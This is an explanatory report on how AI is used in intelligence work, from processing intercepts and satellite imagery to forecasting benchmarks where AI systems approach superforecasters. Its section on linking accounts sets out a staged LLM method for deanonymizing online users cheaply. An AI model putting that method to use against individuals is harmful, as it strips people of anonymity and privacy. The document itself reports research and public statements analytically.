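# AI in intelligence analysis and strategic planning as an advantage that is hard to detect

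## What is intelligence analysis, and what would a hidden lead in it be?

Intelligence analysis turns information about other states and groups into judgements that a decision-maker can use. *AI and Expertise*, an article by Martin, the pen name of a counterintelligence analyst, published by the CIA, describes intelligence as a kind of delegation. A policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, and a military planner cannot inspect an enemy's missiles in person, so they rely on an intelligence service to observe and interpret for them. Their aim is to reduce uncertainty and gain an edge over competitors.

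AI systems now do some of this work. A state or laboratory with far better AI than anyone else could use it to analyze the intercepts, photographs and public records it already has, and to work on its own diplomatic plans. It could gain a good deal without building a weapon or selling a product. Here, "holder" means the side with such a secret advantage, and "rival" means the side it is used against, which may try to detect it.

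### One report, from question to decision

Suppose a country sells piped gas to its neighbour, and the two governments will meet in six weeks to settle a new price. The seller's foreign minister wants to know how badly the neighbour needs a deal before winter.

Practitioners call the stages of intelligence work the intelligence cycle. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *How the IC Works*, an official public guide, lists six: planning, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and evaluation. The CIA's *The intelligence cycle* lists five, omitting evaluation. In practice the work doesn't follow a strict order, since analysts go back for more material halfway through, but the stages are useful for seeing where AI comes in.

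Planning, or tasking, turns the minister's question into requests that specify which telephone links to monitor, which gas storage site to photograph and how often. AI already plays a part in this step. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites, said in May that it expects AI to let users request pictures in ordinary conversation instead of through a complex procedure (NRO, 2026).

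Collection means obtaining the raw material, and three types matter most here. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *What is Intelligence?* defines them roughly as follows. Signals intelligence comes from intercepting people's communications and the emissions of machines such as radars. Imagery intelligence comes from pictures of objects made by cameras, radars or other sensors. Open-source intelligence is material that anyone could get, such as newspapers, broadcasts, websites and commercial databases. For the gas report, the agency has 4,000 hours of calls between the neighbour's energy ministry and its utilities, daily pictures of the storage site and of the port where gas arrives by ship, and a pile of tender notices and regional newspapers. At this stage, AI can run on a satellite and recognise objects as they come into view, which the NRO says it is working on.

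Processing makes the collected material usable. People or software decode messages, transcribe and translate calls, and count ships. Jennifer Ewbank, the CIA's deputy director for digital innovation until early 2024, reports in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community* that the agency uses AI for triage, translation and transcription. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, wants to go further. In Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026), NSA cybersecurity chief David Imbordino predicts that analysts will soon use AI to evaluate scattered pieces of information much faster than they can with current methods, which can take days or weeks.

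In the analysis stage, an analyst works out what the information means. Storage is a quarter below its usual level for the season, an official has told a utility to put off maintenance, and the ministry has asked for quotes on shipped gas and found them expensive. The analyst concludes that the neighbour will probably accept a higher price by early November, gives a level of confidence, and lists what would change that view. The CIA plans to put AI "coworkers" beside its analysts at this stage. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April that they would help draft key judgements, flag trends and check drafts against the agency's standards, but would not do the analysts' thinking (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). Ellis also said that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, and Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence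 report written without humans* (2026) reports that no human took part in the writing. That is a milestone in automation, but it doesn't show how good the report was.

Delivery consists of a two-page paper for the minister and a short conversation. The minister then asks whether the neighbour would pay more for a ten-year contract, and the work starts again. That question also moves the work from analysis into decision support, which means comparing options, predicting how the other side will respond, and preparing a negotiating position. Agencies differ on how much decision support they should provide, but an AI system that can estimate what the neighbour needs can draft the minister's opening offer just as easily.

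### Why agencies hold more than they can read

Nobody listened to all 4,000 hours, which is normal, as official accounts openly acknowledge. *Privacy and Security Inquiry* (March 2015), by the parliamentary Intelligence and Security Committee, describes how GCHQ, the British signals agency it oversees, narrows down what it collects. According to the report, about 100,000 channels in fibre-optic cables carry most of the internet's traffic. GCHQ could in theory tap a small percentage of them, but it taps only a very small percentage of those because processing the data takes too many resources. Filters then discard much of the traffic, and analysts read a tiny part of what remains. Even when GCHQ knows that messages relate to a known national security target, it lacks the capacity to read them all.

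The committee was answering a charge of blanket surveillance, so it had a reason to stress how little GCHQ reads. But it had also taken several thousand pages of written evidence and held 19 oral sessions, and the NSA reported a similarly small share for its own work. The NSA's *The National Security Agency* (2013) put the internet's traffic at 1,826 petabytes a day. The agency "touched" about 1.6% of this, or some 29 petabytes, and selected 0.025% of what it touched, or roughly 7 terabytes a day, for review.

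The mismatch is easier to grasp with pictures. In a 2017 speech, *Small Satellites Big Data*, the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, estimated that reading the next 20 years' images by hand would take eight million analysts. According to the same speech, Corona, the first American photographic satellite programme, took a little over 800,000 images in twelve years. The NRO (2026) announced in April that the newest American constellation made more than 400,000 collections in 2025 alone. A "collection" may not be the same unit as a Corona frame, but the volume is clearly growing. Bill Adkins, the NRO's principal deputy director, said in an August speech that "we don't have enough humans to go through all this" (NRO, 2026).

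Most unread material is surely junk, since the filters exist to pull out what is valuable. How much value remains is an open question, and the best-known American case involved failures of both analysis and collection. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NSA intercepted conversations between one of the future hijackers, Khalid al-Midhar, and a safe house in Yemen. Midhar was living in California at the time. In 2013, while defending its collection programmes, the agency said that it had had neither the tools nor a database to search for the connection. It also said that it had had no US phone number for Midhar and no sign that the phone was in San Diego. By this account, part of the failure was a gap in collection that better analysis could not have closed.

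### Three places to be better

Better AI could improve the gas report by extracting more facts from the stored material, judging better what they mean, or choosing a better action.

Extraction means finding the one call in those 4,000 hours in which an engineer mentions a cracked compressor at the storage site. Judgement means deciding whether the crack will lead to a shortage in December or the engineer was exaggerating to get a bigger budget. Choice means the minister deciding whether to open with a high price, offer the ten-year contract, or find an excuse to delay the talks until the first frost.

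Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, draws a similar line between the basic questions of who, what, when and where and the more advanced ones of why, how and what next. Extraction mostly answers the basic questions, and judgement mostly answers the advanced ones. The two overlap, since a translator who has to choose between "we must sign" and "we should sign" is already making a judgement. Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025), in *Emergent Intelligence*, a proposal by one retired and two serving CIA staff, expect AI to progress from the basic work to the advanced. It would first automate repetitive work and process data, then become a collaborator that combines many sources, and finally a "strategic partner" that monitors world events and helps to devise strategy. They say this depends on large advances in AI. The aim of their final phase is to shape what adversaries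 do through subtle interventions while avoiding direct confrontation.

A holder can have some of these gains without others. It might be astonishingly good at extracting information but have quite ordinary judgement, in which case it knows about the compressor and still misreads the neighbour. It helps to use the word "superhuman" carefully, because it means something different for each gain.

Superhuman extraction means speed and scale, since a person could do each step and another person could check it. In the 2017 speech, the NGA director described a tool that traced the coastline of a river delta between India and Bangladesh in under six minutes, where an analyst would have needed five hours. The tool was about fifty times faster, and superhuman extraction on such narrow tasks is not new. In principle, eight million analysts could match it on the imagery too. A holder's lead would be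 the ability to do this for all its material, in every language, all the time.

Superhuman judgement means being right more often than the best human analysts who have the same material, and being confident only when that confidence is justified. No single report can establish this. If the paper on the minister's desk gives a 70% chance of a deal by November and no deal comes, the estimate may still have been good. Judging accuracy requires many forecasts scored against what happened. Pfaff doubts that AI can think, and points out that the answer a language model gives when asked is that it generates patterns and not new knowledge. A model's description of itself is weak evidence either way, much weaker than a record of scored forecasts.

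In choosing a strategy, the advantage would be insight that no human team would reach however long it worked, such as a sequence of offers and concessions whose point none of the minister's advisers would have seen. This kind of advantage is the hardest to establish, even for the side that holds it, because the talks happen only once and nobody can rerun them with the advisers' plan in place of the machine's. A holder could therefore have the advantage without being certain of it, or wrongly believe they had it.

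Some secrets cannot be found in any archive because, as Ewbank observes, they exist only in the minds of the leaders who keep them. If the neighbour's president has decided to walk out of the talks and has told no one, no intercepted call will reveal it. An analyst with good judgement might still infer the decision from the president's past behaviour, but that would be a guess about a person.

### What an outsider can observe

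A signature is any trace of an activity that an outsider can observe. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Operations Security* (2016), an American military doctrine manual on denying information to adversaries, uses the word a little more narrowly, for whatever makes an action identifiable or makes it stand out. It names uniqueness and stability as the properties that matter. An observer who has watched a force for long enough builds a profile of its normal behaviour and looks for contrasts, which are departures from that profile. The manual rates contrasts as the most reliable means of detection.

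A missile test has about as strong a signature as anything a state does. The motor burns hot, radar can follow the flight, and one branch of intelligence, measurement and signature intelligence, identifies weapons and events by their physical characteristics. The state cannot avoid this exposure because it has to fly the missile to find out whether it works. Launching an AI product is just as public because the company wants strangers to use it, and a rival can sign up and start measuring it the same day.

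The gas report has nothing comparable. The agency uses the same satellites and antennas as last year, and the minister flies to the same talks. Only the quality of a two-page paper has changed, and the neighbour will never read it. This is a low-signature advantage, meaning that its holder can use it while leaving few traces that outsiders can observe or interpret. It still leaves some, because the computers have to be housed somewhere and the minister eventually acts on the paper.

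The AI model doesn't have to be public either. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic had a powerful model that it had not released, and Defense One could write about it because Anthropic had announced a cybersecurity project built around it. Defense One reports that under a presidential order of June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the US government access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order is meant for security testing and the period is short, but it makes it routine for a laboratory and a government to have a model that nobody else can examine.

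Intelligence officials repeatedly announce at conferences that their agencies use AI, but much less is publicly known about how well it works. Privacy International, a campaign group, had to piece together what British agencies do with AI from leaked documents, cryptic procurement requests and public statements. Its report *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, concludes that agencies "appear" to use AI in many ways, including to map relationships and identify targets. Evidence of this sort can show that an agency has a lot of AI, but it would look much the same if that AI were two years ahead of everyone else's.

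The neighbour's delegation across the table sees the minister turn down two offers and accept the third, which is close to the most the neighbour could afford. A minister with superb AI might do that, but so might one who was stubborn or lucky, or who had a spy in the energy ministry. Germany faced a similar puzzle in the Second World War, while Britain was reading its Enigma messages. If one side's analysis became much better, what would the other side see?

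## What can AI do with signals, images and public data already collected?

Much of a holder's gain would come from reading everything it has already stored. One linguist listening to the 4,000 hours of ministry calls for eight hours a day would need 500 working days. At 150 words a minute, the calls contain about 36 million words. Even with transcripts, that is far more than an analyst could read before the talks. Software can transcribe all the calls in a few days and make them searchable.

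### Recorded speech

The software first finds the stretches of a call that contain speech, identifies the language and works out where one speaker stops and another starts. A speech-recognition model then turns the sound into text by estimating which words are most likely, given both the sound and the words on either side. A translation model puts the text into the analyst's language. Another model converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so passages about similar things get similar lists. An analyst who searches for "compressor fault" can then find a passage where an engineer says the big pump is making that noise again, even though he used neither word.

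Errors in a transcript carry over into its translation. If the line is bad, transcription software can mistake the name of a storage site for an ordinary noun, and the translation will read smoothly but be wrong. An analyst therefore has to check the recording before relying on a passage.

Voice recognition also uses embeddings, but here the numbers represent how someone sounds. The software compares a known sample, perhaps from a speech on television, with every voice in the store. If the store holds 50,000 calls and the software wrongly accepts one call in a thousand, it will return about 50 false matches along with the minister's real calls. A person can check 50 short clips in an afternoon, so even a fairly crude matcher is useful if someone listens to the matches.

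Ewbank reports that the CIA already uses AI on language, and the American Civil Liberties Union of Florida lists help with human language processing among the few publicly known uses of AI at the NSA. But there is no public measurement of how accurately either agency's software transcribes or translates real intercepts, or recognises voices in them. Results on clean recordings in major languages are a poor substitute, since the valuable call may be in a regional dialect with traffic noise in the background.

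### Linking people and accounts

Once the calls are transcribed, the agency can try to identify which records belong to the same person. Two phones that call the same five people and connect to the same mast every night probably have one owner. Written accounts are harder to link because the clues are scattered through ordinary prose. Researchers have measured the recent improvement most carefully in linking these accounts.

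Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could identify the people behind online accounts. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities they could confirm because the users had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, summarised each person's posts, and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 people, or 67% of the total (its recall). It named 25 wrongly and gave no name for the rest, so 90% of the names it gave were right (its precision). Each search cost between $1 and $4.

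The researchers then built a system with separate stages, to see which of them did the work:

- A language model extracts identifying details from each person's posts, such as a city, a former employer or a habit of punctuation.
- The system converts these details into embeddings and finds the most similar profiles in a large pool.
- A model with stronger reasoning compares the leading candidates and picks one.
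- The system attaches a confidence score, so that the user can decide how sure to be before accepting a match.

At 99% precision, an older statistical method found 0.1% of the LinkedIn matches. Embedding search alone found 4.4%, and adding the reasoning stage raised this to 45.1%. Most of the gain came from having a model weigh up a shortlist, as an investigator would. On a harder task, matching users across Reddit's film forums, the share found at the same precision rose only from zero to 2.8%.

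Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures may be too high for people who are hiding, since people who publish their LinkedIn address are not, but they expect the rate of wrong guesses to be similar elsewhere. Every target in these tests had a match, however, and precision would fall if many targets could not be found. Suppose an agency runs 1,000 accounts through the web-searching agent and only 100 of them belong to identifiable people. At the measured rates, the agent would name about 67 of those correctly and produce about 74 wrong names across the whole batch, so more than half of its answers would be false. The staged system at its strict setting would find about 45 and give about five wrong names. An agency searching a large store would want the strict setting, though it would miss more than half of the people it could have found.

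A skilled investigator would also have noticed the clues in these experiments, but the cost of finding them has fallen. At a few dollars per person, an agency can afford to investigate every junior official in the energy ministry, where it once had to choose the three who seemed most promising.

### Satellite images

To search images with AI, people first label many examples of an object by hand, such as a radar or a fuel tank, and a model learns from the labels what the object looks like from above. The model then searches new images and returns "detections", which are places where it has probably found the object. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), described this process in GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis*. The NGA has planned to spend more than $700 million on labels, and its director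 of innovation said in April 2024 that the US government had modelled and labelled only about 3% of the planet, according to Bajak (2024), in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*.

*Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (Marcum, Davis and colleagues, 2017) describes an early experiment in which a neural network searched about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China and people reviewed the candidate sites it proposed. This took 42 minutes on average, about 85 times faster than the roughly 60 hours needed for a conventional visual search, with similar accuracy of around 90%. But missile sites of this type have a distinctive layout, and the researchers knew exactly what the network should look for. A disguised site or a new kind of weapon would be much harder to find.

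Official claims have since become bolder but no easier to check. Maven, a Pentagon project that began in 2017, detects objects in imagery and video, and the NGA took over the imagery side in 2023. The NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists among Maven's successes that its models improved "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". It gives no error rates and doesn't describe the test or the people the agency compared the models with.

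Published tests of real military analysts are tiny by comparison. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) tested four Brazilian Air Force image analysts with ten questions on the physics behind their manual for identifying electronic equipment. The analysts could consult the manual, as could an AI system running on a laptop with no internet connection. Both scored eight out of ten, but the AI took 7.1 minutes and the analysts took 26.5 on average. The experiment shows that a small model on a laptop can look things up in a technical manual about as well as trained staff. The analysts also wrote a full report on a target image and rated the work as mentally demanding, but the researchers have not yet tested whether analysts do this job better with the AI's help.

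To detect change, rather than find an object, software lines up two images of the same place, corrects for the angle of the camera and the sun, and marks the differences. Most differences are of no interest, because crops grow, snow melts and people move their cars, so a useful system needs to learn what is normal for each place. If the port in the gas example has received two tankers a week for three years, six in one week deserves an analyst's attention. The NGA describes a programme, Aspen, that would establish such patterns of behaviour and also search for unknown activity at unknown locations. In July 2026 the agency was still asking companies for AI that could detect change across the whole globe (Vance, 2026, *NGA Launches CSO Seeking AI-Powered Global Foundation GEOINT Change Detection Solutions*). This suggests that the agency did not consider the problem solved, though the request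 was for its basic maps and is little evidence of what its secret systems can do.

### Locating a photograph

An ordinary photograph can contain enough clues to show where it was taken, such as the line of a hill, the paint on a kerb or the type of electricity pylon. One approach is to compare the picture with millions of others whose locations are known and copy the location of the nearest match. Another is to have a general AI model that can interpret images reason from the clues. *GEO-Detective* (2025) describes an agent that reasons this way but also uses tools and works in several steps. The agent was more accurate on difficult pictures and cut the share of "unknown" answers by more than half.

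Test scores for programs that work out where a photograph was taken may overstate their ability. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Where or Who?* that on four of five standard tests, most of the test pictures came from photographers whose other pictures were in the reference collection. On one large set of street views, the overlap was 98%. A program could therefore score well by recognising a photographer's camera and habits, without learning much about places. The researchers retrained PLONK, a leading specialised program, on a collection that excluded the test photographers. It named the right country for 47% of the pictures, compared with 73% after training on a collection of the same size that included them.

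Two general commercial models, Gemini-3.8-Flash and GPT-6.1-Sol, came first and second once the researchers had corrected for this, though neither had used a reference collection. Customers around the world can use both models, so a state with a secret model would have to outperform them, and not only last year's specialised software, to have much of a lead.

An agency might benefit from the flaw that Jiang and colleagues found. If it has stored earlier pictures from the same account, it can find the place by recognising the photographer. Private archives could therefore help an agency in ways that a fair academic test is designed to exclude.

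### Joining public fragments

Suppose the gas company invites bids on its website for a set of compressor seals. A regional newspaper reports that a road near the storage site will close for two nights so a heavy load can pass. An engineer writes online that he is looking forward to "finally" finishing a job in November, and a shipping database shows a cargo from a compressor manufacturer. Together, these public details suggest that the site's main compressor will be out of action until late autumn, which the neighbour would want to hide.

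To draw a conclusion from separate items, the AI has to extract a place, date and object from each, decide which items concern the same site, and find an explanation that fits them all. The second step is essentially the same matching problem as linking two accounts. The third is closer to judgement, and its result can be wrong even if every item is true.

Anthropic published 125 interviews with scientists, partly redacted to protect their identities. Lermen and colleagues picked 33 in which the scientists discussed their past research and had an AI agent try to identify them. The agent proposed 11 names. The team judged nine to be correct and found details in the other two interviews that contradicted the match. They had no answer key, so the exact success rate is uncertain. Still, descriptions of research that would seem harmless to a casual reader were enough for the agent to identify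 several of the scientists.

The best-known intelligence case dates from 2019, when the company Rhombus Power used AI to search mostly internet and dark-web data for people and firms in China's illicit fentanyl trade, in an operation called Sable Spear. According to Bajak, the search found twice as many companies and 400% more people engaged in illegal or suspicious business compared with human analysis alone. Rhombus Power also used generative AI to write summaries of evidence for possible criminal cases, three years before ChatGPT came out. American officials publicised the results and gave them to the Chinese authorities.

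"400% more" means five times as many people. Bajak doesn't report how many analysts did the human-only work, how long they had, whether they searched the same sources, or how many of the extra names turned out to be traffickers. Flagging more people improves recall only if enough of them belong on the list, and "suspicious" is a loose criterion. Sable Spear is good evidence that AI could widen a search in 2019, but it doesn't show how much more accurate the search became. The experiments on linking accounts are a better guide to accuracy.

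### Reading an old archive again

Those experiments also provide the clearest measurement of what better analysis can achieve without new data. Using the same people's posts, the older statistical method found a thousandth of the matches at 99% precision, while the AI system found nearly half.

Intelligence archives should gain value in the same way. In the gas example, the agency may have a call from 2023 in which an engineer complains about "the Austrian unit". At the time, the software couldn't make out his accent, and an analyst would have ignored the remark anyway. If the agency learns this month that a certain Austrian compressor tends to crack, it can transcribe the old calls again with a better model and search for every mention of one, without collecting anything new. Similarly, once analysts know that a building is a pumping station, they can check archived images to find out when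 the digging started.

The number of possible connections also grows faster than the archive. A store of *n* records contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 records make about half a million pairs and 2,000 make about two million. Human analysts could never check more than a small fraction of them. The staged approach to linking accounts makes the problem manageable by using a search that needs little compute to discard nearly all the pairs before a more demanding model processes the rest. Nearly all the possible pairs are worthless, and the number of chances for a false match grows as quickly as the number of pairs.

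Long records can also be used to train AI models. Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, said that the NGA was starting to train the best commercial models on its own past reports. The agency had more than 290 petabytes in cloud storage, which he said was more than all the other American intelligence agencies. A rival that bought a comparable commercial model would still lack those reports, so two states with the same AI could get quite different results from it.

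Later models can only analyze data that was kept, however, so they cannot read the traffic that GCHQ's filters discard. Encrypted messages stay unreadable unless someone breaks the encryption. Some information also becomes less useful over time. A phone number from 2015 is probably useless, while a voice, a family relationship or the floor plan of a bunker can stay useful for decades.

### What agencies have put to use

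The NGA has been the most forthcoming of the American agencies, and its claims are the easiest to examine. Whitworth said in 2025 that its software had produced 7,500 maps of Latin America in about seven and a half weeks, a job that would have taken seven and a half years under the previous process. That implies a speed-up of about 50 times. He also said that a single map now took 20 minutes instead of about two months, which implies a speed-up of several thousand times. The 50-fold figure is more useful because it covers the whole job, including the work around the tool.

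Whitworth's most striking claim was that 20 soldiers using Maven had matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000 people, which the military had long treated as its benchmark for efficiency. He did not define performance, and the Maven team also had the benefit of two decades of improvements in communications and sensors. The figure of 20,000 users is firmer. It shows that armed forces use Maven widely, but they might do so even if it were merely convenient.

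Some of the NGA's products now reach readers without any human involvement. They are labeled "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) on the border, and the label shows whether a machine interpreted the image, distributed the product or did both. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that Whitworth described the practice at a conference in June 2025. The CIA announced its own AI-generated report ten months later. If that report was a first, as Semafor suggested, it was only the first of its kind, because the NGA was already circulating image products made without human involvement.

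The CIA ran more than 300 AI projects in 2025, including data processing and translation, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. Michael Ellis, the deputy director, expects the planned AI "coworkers" to be in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years, and officers to be managing teams of AI agents within a decade. By 2024, thousands of analysts across the American intelligence agencies were using an earlier tool, Osiris, which summarised public and commercial data with notes on its sources and answered follow-up questions. Ellis told The Washington Times (2025) that the agency was also bringing models onto its secret networks, where they could reach intercepts and human agents' reports. The CIA has not published a comparison of its analysts' work with and without AI, or said how many of the projects were worth keeping.

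The CIA has also reorganised to get new tools faster. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) reports that the agency has set up a single office to deal with companies, and that the office has already talked to Amazon, Google, Dell and SpaceX. The changes followed a June 2026 presidential memorandum directing the intelligence agencies to buy AI more quickly.

British agencies have disclosed less. The heads of the CIA and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, said in 2024 that they used AI to summarise material, generate ideas and find key information in large amounts of data. Privacy International notes that in July 2025 a government fund that invests in security technology received an extra £330 million over four years, and that the Financial Times reported in 2021 that Amazon would host data for the intelligence agencies. None of this shows how well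 the British systems work.

Chinese use is even harder to establish. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some at military institutions, had adapted an early version of Meta's freely available Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool intended to gather and process intelligence. The researchers said it did better than some other models, but they did not explain how they had measured this or say whether the military had put it to use. A research paper like this shows interest and some technical skill, but it does not show what China's intelligence services run on their own networks.

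The NSA has probably used AI for longer than any of these, at least on signals. Its deputy director, Kosiba, says in GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China* that the agency has done so for decades and now wants access to "all models". In 2023 its director said that it used AI primarily for signals intelligence, according to Defense One's *NSA ‘recently completed’ AI strategic study, director says*. Its cybersecurity chief hopes that AI will cut days or weeks of sifting, but this is still a plan. A new mission centre for AI is also still planned, and Collins reports that it should reach full capacity in January 2027.

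However, the government has evaluated the NSA's AI. In August 2021 the NSA and the Defense Department announced that their inspectors general, who audit them, would jointly assess how the agency was integrating AI into its signals intelligence. The inspectors issued their report in October 2022, but neither body had released it, even in declassified form, when the ACLU filed a freedom-of-information request in March 2024 (ACLU, 2024).

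## How good is AI at forecasting, strategy and diplomacy?

Agencies keep most of their evaluations secret, so outsiders rely on public tests to learn how good AI's judgement is. The most informative tests are of forecasting, because anyone can check a forecast once its date has passed. Tests of strategy and diplomacy rarely have a right answer to check against.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began scoring political forecasts in the 1980s. According to *AI can forecast the future* (Harford, 2026), he had noticed that respected analysts disagreed about how the cold war was going. He collected checkable predictions from a growing range of experts and found that they were barely more accurate than random guesses. He later found a small group of people who did much better. These "superforecasters", who have a proven record of unusually accurate probability forecasts, are now the standard that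 AI developers try to beat.

### What a better probability is worth

The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25.

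Exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected score under this rule. If the true chance of an event is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term comes from the randomness of the event, which no forecaster can remove. The second is the forecaster's error, which is zero only when *q* equals *p*. When the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% has an expected score of 0.21. One who says 90% has an expected score of 0.25, the same as one who says 50%.

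The earlier example of the minister who sells gas to a neighbour can show what accuracy is worth to a government. The minister can demand a higher price now, or wait and keep the old one. A demand brings in an extra $60 million if the neighbour gives in and costs $40 million if the neighbour buys shipped gas instead. If *p* is the chance that the neighbour gives in, the demand is worth making when 60*p* is greater than 40(1 − *p*), which is when *p* is above 40%.

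Suppose the minister faces many choices like this, and the other side gives in half the time. If an analyst always says 50%, the minister acts every time, for an average gain of $10 million. A better analyst correctly gives 80% to half of the cases and 20% to the rest. The minister then acts only on the 80% cases, gaining an average of $40 million on each, or $20 million across all the cases. The better analyst has a Brier score of 0.16, compared with 0.25 for the first, and the minister gains twice as much on average.

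But some gains in accuracy make no difference. If a new AI system changes an estimate from 80% to a more accurate 90%, the minister still makes the same demand. A better estimate helps only when it falls on the other side of the 40% line, so whoever has the system would gain most on close calls with a lot of money or many lives at stake.

### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs ForecastBench, an ongoing contest that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Each round has 500 questions, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the contest's code and data. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of violent incidents. The other half are "market questions", which come from platforms where people bet on events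 or estimate their probability.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries, fetches recent material and discards whatever is stale or irrelevant. Several language models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and produces the final number.

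The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. These results don't prove that the AI systems and the superforecasters are equally good, because data this noisy could easily fail to reveal a small but real difference. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

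AI did best on dataset questions, which reward looking up a lot of data and working out base rates, meaning how often something normally happens. On a preliminary ranking that uses only these questions, 17 entries placed above the superforecasters. Cassi's system also beat the superforecasters on market questions, which more often need judgement about one-off events. It was the first identified AI system to do so.

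By the autumn, the typical superforecaster and the best specialised AI had almost identical overall scores. Harford reports 68.9 for the superforecaster, 68.8 for the AI, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models with no special tuning. On this index, an infallible forecaster scores 100 and one who always says 50% scores 50. The institute calculates it by adjusting the Brier score for how hard the questions were, taking the square root, subtracting it from 1 and multiplying by 100. A score of 68.9 therefore corresponds to an adjusted Brier score of about 0.097, and 62.8 to about 0.138. The gap between an ordinary person and a superforecaster is about 0.04, a bit less than half of the improvement that doubled the minister's return.

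### Professionals against bots

ForecastBench's superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and today's AI systems answer different questions. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids this problem by having people and AI bots answer the same questions in the same season.

In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. It compared a team forecast from the professionals with one from the ten bots that had done best on the other questions, and scored the two teams against each other. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' probabilities.

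The results since 2024 are below. Zero would mean the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals were ahead.

| Season | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which Metaculus published on December 1. The gap's p-value is 0.935, so if the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that big more than nine times in ten. The improvement between spring and summer is also too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.784). The large change came between mid-2025 and early 2026, when a lead of 20 points shrank to about one.

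Individual professionals still do better than individual bots. In summer they took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. Larger teams of bots did worse, and a team of all 274 lost by 12 points. In spring, the bots beat the professionals on questions that asked for a number and lost on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, though Metaculus warns that these samples are small.

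An AI has also won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to anyone. In spring 2026, people took first and second place, and an AI from the company Preseen came third. On August 20, a bot called laertes was leading the summer cup with 661 points to 621 for the best human, and bots held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). In September, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that an AI had won the seasonal cup for the first time.

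One cup is weak evidence, however, because it has only about fifty questions. Alexander says in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that every such contest involves a lot of luck. With hundreds of entrants, the winner is usually both good and lucky. The head-to-head tournaments are better evidence, and they show a near tie.

De Neufville is a forecaster who works with Preseen, so he has a stake in AI forecasting, but in 2025 he wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now thinks judgement matters less than he had believed, because people often use it in place of analysis they don't have time to do. An AI system can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He also lists faults, such as misapplied probability, overconfidence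 and trouble with some web pages.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputed the claim of parity within days. Its *Not So Fast* makes two main complaints, about the people in the comparison and about market prices.

The human scores on ForecastBench date from July 2024, when superforecasters answered the questions largely alone and had little chance to update their forecasts. Normally they discuss questions and revise their forecasts as news comes in, and experiments have found that teams beat individuals. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that its comparison grows less reliable with time, and it promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

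Metaculus's results address part of this complaint, because its professionals compete in the same season as the bots. Good Judgment cited Metaculus to support its own case, saying that the professionals had led by a large margin in every quarterly competition. That claim fits the 2024 and 2025 results much better than the two from 2026. But taking the median of ten forecasts differs from having ten people argue for a week, and nobody has yet run the contest that Good Judgment wants, in which teams deliberate and update their forecasts on questions chosen by real decision-makers.

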